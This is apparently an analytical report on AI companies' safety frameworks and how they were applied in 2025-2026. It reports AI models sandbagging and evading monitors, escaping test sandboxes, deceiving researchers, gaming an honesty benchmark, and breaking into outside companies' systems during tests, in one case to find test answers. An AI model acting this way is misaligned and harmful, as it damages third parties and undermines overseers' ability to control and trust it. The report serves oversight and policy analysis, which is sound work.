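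In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and less often includes incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes get past the monitors while sabotaging a task. These findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Still, monitoring is one of OpenAI's most expensive safeguards, and it works less well on Astra, the first model for which the company required it for all tool use.

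The isolation also needed more work. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program) and new routes to the internet.

The pauses also seem to have interrupted some safety research along with everything else, since OpenAI wrote that it was moving "safety and alignment workloads" to the secure environments first. Moving that research first limited the loss. OpenAI did not say how much of it had stopped, or whether engineers had left other safety projects to rebuild the systems.

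### Whether a few weeks is a real constraint

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement. It said it had delayed parts of the release but never gave the original date, so the delay could have been shorter than 27 days. Even a few weeks matter when companies release models this quickly. OpenAI followed Astra with two smaller GPT-6 models on 22 September and planned another major version for October.

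The August pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI or another company would accept a long delay, for example if safeguards for a Critical model took a year to build and a rival was about to release something similar. OpenAI could meet its own requirements within a month, using its existing engineers and extra computing power. Anthropic had faced a requirement that might have taken years to meet, and it changed its policy before the requirement applied. A rule that causes a delay of a few weeks can still be useful, particularly if staff use the time to fix a known weakness.

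The framework also did not determine when the pause should end. OpenAI restarted its largest run once it was satisfied that its new requirements were in place. It could have set those requirements lower, and outsiders would have had no published standard on which to base an objection.

### A cancelled launch that no threshold required

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, however, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside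 its assigned tasks.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, gave a narrower description. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports her saying that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

No threshold in the April 2025 framework required OpenAI to cancel the launch. The framework sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for deception. It also does not require a new model to be at least as honest as the last one.

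Deception appears instead in a "research category" called Undermining Safeguards. If a model already has High or Critical abilities in another area, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would work despite the model's tendency to deceive. GPT-6.1 Astra probably fell under this rule, since it was the successor to a Critical model. OpenAI can meet the requirement by arguing that the model has good values, though this would be difficult after such test results. It can also argue that monitoring would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access to carry them out. The framework therefore made the release harder to justify but did not rule it out.

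OpenAI may have been applying a stricter rule that it had not published. It had announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. For Astra, it had also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. It did not publish a passing score when it described those tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard or senior staff disliked the results.

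OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. A model that misreports its own work is a worse assistant, and customers already had a leading product in GPT-6 Astra. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, whereas in August it had delayed a release and then gone ahead. On the available evidence, it gave up more over a risk for which its framework set no threshold than it had in August.

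The pause fits Karnofsky's view that a company with safety-minded staff can respond well to problems not foreseen in its policy. It also shows the weakness of relying on such staff, because OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with extra monitoring and argued that it had followed its framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's safeguards for models that its own staff use. A published limit on deception would let outsiders check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to the next model.

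## Tests as conditions for release at xAI and Google DeepMind

In August 2025, a year before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, made it a condition of release that a model lie on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. OpenAI's framework had no such limit on deception. Google DeepMind uses looser wording, which leaves its staff to judge whether a new model needs new tests.

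### How MASK measures lying

In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) planned to update its framework within three months, but the update took six. The finished *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August, required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" for deployment (xAI, 2025). The company put this rule under loss of control because a tendency to deceive may make it harder for people to control an AI system.

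MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a public set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester records the model's answer under pressure, asks about the same matter in a separate conversation to find out what the model believes, and compares the two. In a hypothetical example, the tester tells a model to write publicity for a drinks company and then asks whether the drink contains sugar. If the model answers no, but answers yes when asked neutrally, it has lied. If it is wrong about the sugar in both conversations, it has made a mistake, which does not count as a lie.

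xAI counts a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, and then divides the number of lies by the number of questions. A muddled model therefore gets a better score. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts them on 480. Its dishonesty rate is 48%, which passes, although it lied on 60% of the questions where it could have.

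xAI did not explain why it chose one half. Grok 4, which it already offered to the public, scored 43%, so the limit was a little above what the company had already achieved.

### From a limit to an indicator

Six days after publishing the rule, xAI reported a score of 71.9% for a new programming model. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI suggested that the score was partly due to safety training that taught the model to answer any request not clearly prohibited. The company argued that the score raised no serious concern because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. Yet xAI also wrote in the card that it ran the test because customers could use the model for general chat.

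The framework's last section did allow that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark. xAI did not cite that passage or mention the limit in the card.

Brittney Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that loss of control is arguably a bigger risk with a model that acts on its own than with one that only talks. A coding agent edits files and runs programs, so a false account of its work could hide real damage. xAI had run MASK without the software that lets the model act as an agent, so the score was poor evidence of how honest the model would be while coding. That supports the company's view that the test was irrelevant, but it also means xAI reported no honesty test for the model's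 intended use.

A second model exceeded the limit in September. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% with reasoning switched off. xAI offered no exemption this time. It found that adding a few sentences telling the model to be truthful to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) cut the rates to 21% and 54%. The card states in one passage that xAI had put such an instruction in place, but in another that the deployed prompt contained none. xAI advised developers who particularly needed truthful answers to keep reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

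In November, Grok 4.1 was just under the limit, with a dishonesty rate of 49% in its Thinking version and 46% without reasoning. (Gallagher mistakenly calls the 49% an honesty rate.) xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced lying, although both versions lied more often than Grok 4. With 1,000 questions, the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points, so 49% is not reliably different from 50%.

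On 30 December xAI (2025) kept the rule unchanged in a new framework written to comply with California's law. The rule was presumably still in force in April 2026, when the company released Grok 4.20 in two modes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 27% for the ordinary mode on a "modified version" of MASK. It gives no score for the other mode, in which several copies of the model work together, because the test's instructions interfered with the copies' instructions. xAI released that mode without reporting a result on the test that its framework made a condition of deployment.

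xAI dropped the limit from its framework of 30 June 2026, which it still cited in August. It also dropped an earlier requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI (2026) calls evaluations "a precondition for release" and says it will go ahead only if the risks are "acceptable". The framework mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no numbers for them, and the final decision rests on an overall judgement of the evidence.

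xAI still measures honesty, with a regraded test it calls MASK-Rectified. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the figure for the newer model is one that the company corrected within days of publishing the card.

| Model | Card published | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
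| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | April 2026 | None reported | None reported |
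| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

### What an exact number gains and loses

Readers can compare xAI's August 2025 framework with its model cards and see that two models exceeded the limit. No one could make the same kind of check against OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, or xAI's current requirement that risks be acceptable. Because MASK is public, outsiders could in principle also have run it on any Grok model they could buy access to, though xAI's own regraded version would be harder to repeat.

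But a company can meet a numerical threshold without changing much. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt cut Grok 4 Fast's score in reasoning mode by more than half, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Grok 4.20 may be another. xAI thinks the model's better score could come from better instruction following. It attributes a new weakness to the same ability. Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 32% of trials in which the system prompt encouraged it, twice the rate for Grok 4. If xAI is right on both counts, better instruction following improved the honesty score but also made the model easier to misuse.

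The biology limit had a similar gap, because the framework did not specify whether it covered requests containing text designed to get past xAI's filter. The filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, which was within the limit of 1 in 20, but it missed 20% of those that also contained such text. The model itself might still have refused some of the requests the filter missed.

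A company can also change what its test counts. MASK-Rectified does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, which is reasonable because an actor reading a villain's lines deceives nobody. If much of Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9% was role-play, enforcing the rule would have held back a fairly harmless product, the sort of mistake Karnofsky expects from rules written in advance. However, xAI has not published the new models' scores under the old grading or the old models' scores under the new grading, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall from 49% to under 2% comes from more honest models and how much from the change in grading.

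The most serious complaint is that the number measured the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the site of the company scorecard AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The worry there is that a capable model will pursue its own aims and hide them. Such a model might answer all 1,000 questions honestly, particularly if it could tell it was being tested, a problem that xAI acknowledges in its framework. Conversely, a model that writes misleading publicity because it was instructed to may just be obedient.

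The rule probably placed little burden on xAI. Asking a model 1,000 questions takes little effort, and xAI mentions no delayed launch in any of the cards. The rule therefore probably didn't displace much other safety work, but there is also no clear sign that it changed a release decision.

### Google DeepMind's framework and the Deep Think update

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, told 80,000 Hours that critics had found Google's first Frontier Safety Framework weak and unambitious, and had complained that it never used the word "commit". Shah, who was speaking for himself and not for the company, considers the omission a strength. He said Google is "very paranoid about commitments", so it writes down only what it is ready to keep doing, and he finds its statements easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

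Gallagher notes that the major American developers, including Google, pledged at the Seoul summit to adhere to their frameworks. By early 2026, Google's framework called for evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that Deep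 Think had probably been running on this newer model. If so, the public used it for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

That conclusion is an inference from the timing. ARC-AGI-2 also has no direct connection with weapons or hacking, and some of the gain may come from comparing a special mode with an ordinary model. Even so, a score that nearly triples is hard to call anything but a material increase in performance. Google's extra evaluations may have been good, but when it launched Deep Think, outsiders had only a spokesperson's word for them. Outsiders could check xAI against a number, but they had none for Google, which decides for itself what counts as "material".

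### Shah's case against commitments

Shah uses "commitment" to mean a public statement that a company will do something in future and will not change its mind. He objects to such commitments because research keeps changing which action is best. Two or three years before the interview, he said, people in the field liked the idea of adding papers and forum posts on AI alignment to the text a model is first trained on, so that it would know more about alignment and could help with the research. Now most think roughly the opposite, that companies should filter this material out. A model trained on a lot of text about malicious AI may learn to act maliciously itself after careless training or an unlucky prompt. It may also learn in detail what safeguards its developers plan to use, which would help a misaligned model evade them. A company that had committed to following the earlier advice would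 now be making its models more dangerous.

Shah also thinks commitments do not work, because a company that wants to get out of one can always do so. His example is Anthropic's RSP. Early versions used the word "commit" freely, and later versions replaced much of that language with something weaker. He said this before version 3.0 appeared. He thinks Anthropic was right to make the changes but wrong to have used such strong language in the first place. In his view, a company under pressure will find a way around any rule written in advance, unless the rule is so strict that it imposes huge burdens, which companies will not accept in the current political climate. xAI's treatment of MASK closely fits his prediction that companies will find ways around such rules.

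He argues that even promises of openness can backfire. A company that promised to share its weapons evaluations with outside testers might have to give dangerous information to organisations with weaker security than Google's. He is more sympathetic to promises of this kind, but would still rather have outside auditors judge what companies actually do.

Shah adds that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, many languages and following instructions, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage others. Google DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. If Shah is right, a rule that demands a change to the model leaves room for fewer other safety improvements, and hiring more safety staff would not create much more room. Filters outside the model are much easier to change.

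The two main objections are in tension. If a company can drop a commitment whenever it likes, an outdated one will not bind it for long, and Google could have stopped adding alignment papers. Shah could reply that conscientious companies would hesitate to break their word while others would not, so commitments would burden the wrong firms. That is plausible, but it implies that commitments bind some companies to some extent.

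His training-data example also concerns a method, and methods go out of date faster than aims. A promise to keep criminals from stealing a model, or to keep its rate of lying below some level, would still have made sense after the change of opinion. Tests of such aims still need revising, as MASK's treatment of role-play shows. A company could report results under both the old and new grading for a time, which would let it revise a test without losing the benefit of a fixed number.

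Shah's alternative relies on the judgement of informed people, either inside the company or in outside bodies with good access. At Google DeepMind, his team has only an advisory role. He can take a concern to his manager, who can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule that recommendation. Shah considers this healthy because he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information, not opposing them. Outsiders cannot see that information, so they would have to trust people they do not know to prevail in private discussions at a company with a strong commercial interest in launching.

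### Shah's case against compulsory tests before launch

Shah thinks it is probably a mistake to want companies to finish testing a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, as many people in AI safety do. Companies try to release a finished model as soon as they can, so the people running pre-launch tests are under constant pressure to be quick. His team can push for more time, but only up to a point, and he believes it could do better evaluations without the deadline.

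He also sees little benefit. AI abilities improve fairly smoothly, so a company can estimate the next model's abilities reasonably well from the last one's. If a model tested a month ago was under the warning thresholds, the safety buffer covers whatever the new model has gained since. Shah says Google's framework has worked this way since its first version, and the company's initial answer about Deep Think used the same reasoning.

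He also argues that checks before public release come too late for the danger he works on, misaligned models. Such a model can more easily do harm inside the company, where staff give it many permissions, than outside, where it cannot reach its own weights. Employees may have been using it for some time before launch.

This last argument is persuasive for misalignment, but it supports testing earlier, before staff use a model widely, as OpenAI began to do with Astra. It does not apply to misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon generally has to wait until the model is on sale. For that risk, the public launch is still the natural deadline for testing.

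Requiring tests before release creates pressure to rush them, but if they were optional, a busy company could put them off until after the launch or skip them. A company that wants careful tests could keep the requirement, set a minimum time for testing, and accept a later release.

The buffer depends on an accurate forecast, and Anthropic gave up its numerical buffer because it could not forecast reliably enough. Shah thinks an unexpected leap in ability is unlikely, but he accepts that if AI begins to do much of the research, progress could become very fast in calendar time, even if it stays smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. A buffer worth six months of progress would last three months if the pace doubled, and six weeks if it quadrupled. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated research makes this a practical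 concern. A month-old result would be safe to rely on only if the company noticed the acceleration and widened the buffer in time.

Shah makes one large exception: he says a company does need to test a model before release if its argument for safety rests on the model not being inclined to do harm. A model's abilities may be predictable, but its behaviour depends on details of the later stages of training, where small changes can have big effects. Google DeepMind already tests models before release for more ordinary harms, such as helping to write a suicide note or incite violence, and it will not launch a model if the results are bad enough.

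xAI's scores bear him out. In the three months after it adopted its rule, the company published MASK results ranging from 46% to 71.9% for models from the same developer, and switching off the reasoning in Grok 4 Fast added 16 points. Nobody could have inferred those figures from Grok 4's 43%. Honesty is therefore the kind of property a company should measure afresh in every version it releases, including the multi-agent mode for which xAI reported no score.

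## Accidents during model testing in 2026 and what the frameworks covered

In 2026, some model tests caused harm. While staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing their models, the models got into other organisations' computer systems. All four companies had a frontier safety framework, so the accidents are a good test of the claim that frameworks based on a list of dangerous abilities miss important risks.

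### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident was the most serious. On 8 July, AI agents reached the internet during a routine internal test of hacking ability, for which staff had switched off some safeguards. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The accident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

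Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet, and connected it to the intrusion the next day. It made this public on 21 July, calling the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the following day.

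### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

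In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in in records that its first search had missed. This break-in dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three dated from April. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

All four accidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside security firm. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, an early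 version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic came to judge the incidents more harshly. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It called the incidents "serious" and found that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to finish their task. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release.

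### Meta, Google and the October report

CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case on 5 August, caused by a testing partner's error that gave the model internet access. The partner was again Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Johnson also lists Google among the developers whose models escaped their test environments that summer.

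On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its tests and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions to get data that required a fee or an access code. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. In one case, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Fortune also reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

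### What each framework covered

The table shows whether each framework listed cyberattacks as a risk and whether any of its rules applied before release. The entries for Meta and Google come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company | Cyberattacks listed | Rules that applied before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Safeguards during development, but only for models at or approaching the Critical level |
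| Anthropic | No | Reporting on some internal models, including how the company monitors them |
| Meta | Yes | Conditions for halting development |
| Google | Yes | Conditions for halting development |

Anthropic's RSP had never set a threshold for cyberattacks, and GovAI notes that version 3.0 dropped the earlier promise of continued assessment in February 2026, without explanation. Later versions have not restored it. Anthropic's notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 list no such change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still current on 2 December, has four thresholds, which cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

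GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have decided cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the separate framework Anthropic published to comply with California's law covers cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control. In June 2026, the company also proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026).

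### When the category is missing

When a checklist leaves out a risk, as the RSP did with cyberattacks, staff who work from the list may give that risk less time, and outsiders have no promise to hold the company to.

However, the omission probably made little difference in this case. Anthropic had been running hacking tests since February 2025 without any RSP threshold for them. The other three companies listed cyberattacks in their frameworks and had accidents anyway. OpenAI was especially alert to the danger. Seven months before the break-in, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

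A risk category can also be too narrow. People usually worry that criminals or hostile states will use a model to carry out cyberattacks. In these accidents nobody wanted an attack on a real target, so safeguards designed to make a model refuse malicious customers' requests would have addressed only part of the problem.

### When the rule applies at the wrong time

A framework can list the right risk but require protection too late. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for High-level models only by the time they are released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have reached that deadline.

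The stricter rule for Critical models covers development, but OpenAI first suspected that it had such a model, Astra, more than three weeks after the break-in. If OpenAI had forecast that the prototype would reach the Critical level, the framework would have required protection earlier. OpenAI has not said that it made such a forecast.

This points to a circular problem in any framework built on capability thresholds. A company tests a model to learn how dangerous it is, and to measure its full ability, staff remove the safeguards that the customer version would have. The model is therefore least restricted before the company knows how dangerous it is. If strong containment depends on the test results, it comes after the testing, which is the riskiest part of the work.

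Anthropic's rules had a similar weakness. Its Risk Reports cover only some internal models and appear months apart, which is too slow to catch an agent while it is attacking the wrong company. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The accidents support Shah's argument that a check at public release comes too late for harm a model does on its own.

### When an ordinary control fails

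No capability threshold covers whether a test machine's internet connection is closed, but an open connection directly caused Anthropic's four break-ins. The company believes they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had not put clear limits in the instructions, checked that the environment was sealed or set up monitoring that could intervene in time.

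OpenAI's isolation was stronger, since its agents had to find a previously unknown software flaw to get out. But ordinary weaknesses made the accident worse. Many research jobs shared login details, and the managers responsible for incidents did not realise that agents were leaving one another messages. The decision to let the June test continue was also a matter of routine incident response.

These failures resemble the problem Karnofsky worried about, that Anthropic's focus on model theft drew attention away from general security. But they do not prove that compliance work displaced better safety work, because neither company has reported that staff neglected the test environments to meet a framework requirement.

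Anthropic's account offers some evidence against blaming the checklist, because a team with considerable freedom to choose what mattered most overlooked a problem that the written policy also did not cover. In April 2026 the company's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says the team acted on its own initiative, prompted by more capable models and heavier use of agents, and mentions no RSP requirement. It also says the work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

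### The case for the frameworks

The companies could reply that their frameworks were never meant to prevent accidents this small. Version 3.4 of the RSP reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Copying a few hundred rows of a company's data is a crime when a person does it, but it is far less severe than that. A framework that set a rule for every network connection would also soon accumulate the kind of clutter that Raheemy and colleagues found on building sites.

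This is a fair defence of the thresholds, but the small amount of harm is less reassuring because it was partly luck. When Anthropic reran parts of the research model's attack, the model usually carried on instead of stopping. The public software library's own security systems removed Mythos 5's harmful package after about an hour. OpenAI calls its accident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. A company that cannot contain today's models during a test has little reason to expect that it could contain a far more capable one, and the frameworks are supposed to prevent that loss of control.

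The frameworks also had some effect after the accidents. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring and isolating models during tests, so outside readers can compare the company's later practice with what it described. OpenAI planned to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group.

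General duties may have helped more, because they don't require anyone to predict the type of accident. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Anthropic went public six days after finding its first three cases, and OpenAI did so one day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident. Neither company credited the law in its announcement, and OpenAI would have struggled to stay silent once Hugging Face was investigating. The deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so it doesn't make companies look for them. Anthropic's January case could have stayed hidden if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted a search.

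### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted access to it. It required stronger isolation for code that models write, so that compromising one system would no longer be enough to reach the internet. It also centralised its incident response. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools, and it paused some training while it rebuilt these defences. It intends its revised Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release.

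Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and watch the model as it works. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain clear even if a connection turns out to be open, because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" would then be false. After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

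Some of these measures still have gaps. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on the July incidents. But a separate monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. In a simulated version of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

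Meta and Google appear to have published no comparable account of their changes. Irregular must meet Anthropic's new rules to test Anthropic's unreleased models, so its tests of Meta's models may become safer too.

Most of Anthropic's new rules for testers are themselves checklist items. Checking that a test machine is offline takes much less effort than building weapons classifiers, and Anthropic says proper isolation would have prevented all four break-ins. The same precaution would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents found a way out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

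## How well companies have kept their safety pledges

Accidents and broken rules become known when a company documents them or someone notices, so the cases above are not a representative sample of how companies behave. Three research groups have each scored many companies against the same list of criteria, and all three gave low marks. But they mostly scored text the companies had published, which is an incomplete guide to what the companies did.

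### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to make AI-generated content identifiable, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

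The White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept these commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff have access. They then read what each company had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only if these documents showed that the company had done what the indicator described.

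OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six highest scorers were all among the earliest signatories, who signed in July 2023, and each scored at least 60%. Inflection was the only July signatory outside the top six. These scores imply that the top six averaged at least 64%, while the other ten companies averaged no more than about 47%.

This gap may have causes other than greater sincerity among the July signatories. Several of the September signatories mainly build products on other companies' models, and Wang and colleagues note that a promise to secure model weights is a poor fit for a company that largely doesn't develop models. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and two of the 30 indicators concern a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.

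The companies averaged only 17% on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must together have earned 8 of the 15 points available to them.

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that disclosed nothing was scored as failing. Yet only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have guarded its weights well and told nobody, perhaps with good reason, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. The 17% therefore reflects how much outsiders could confirm, and the weights may have been much better protected than it suggests. Still, companies can disclose some of their security measures safely. In May 2025, five months after the study's cut-off, Anthropic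 publicly described many of its security controls without exposing the weights.

The method can also be too generous. Because the researchers used only the companies' own publications, not leaks or journalism, a company could earn a point for a practice it described well but carried out badly. The total also mixes serious matters with minor ones. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and the security of model weights for three, so if each indicator counts equally, a company that left its weights unguarded could still score 90%.

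The scores also can't show what the pledges achieved, because some companies were already red-teaming their models and would have continued without a promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it published a score, the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

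Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best existing answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
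| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Settling who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The criteria on acceptable risk show how demanding the standard is. Ideally, a company would state the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, such as a chance of less than one in 100,000 per year that its models cause a thousand deaths (an invented example). It would then choose a measurable sign of danger and, if that sign appears, commit to a measurable strength of safeguard calculated to keep the risk below the limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerance for risk, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

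Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail.

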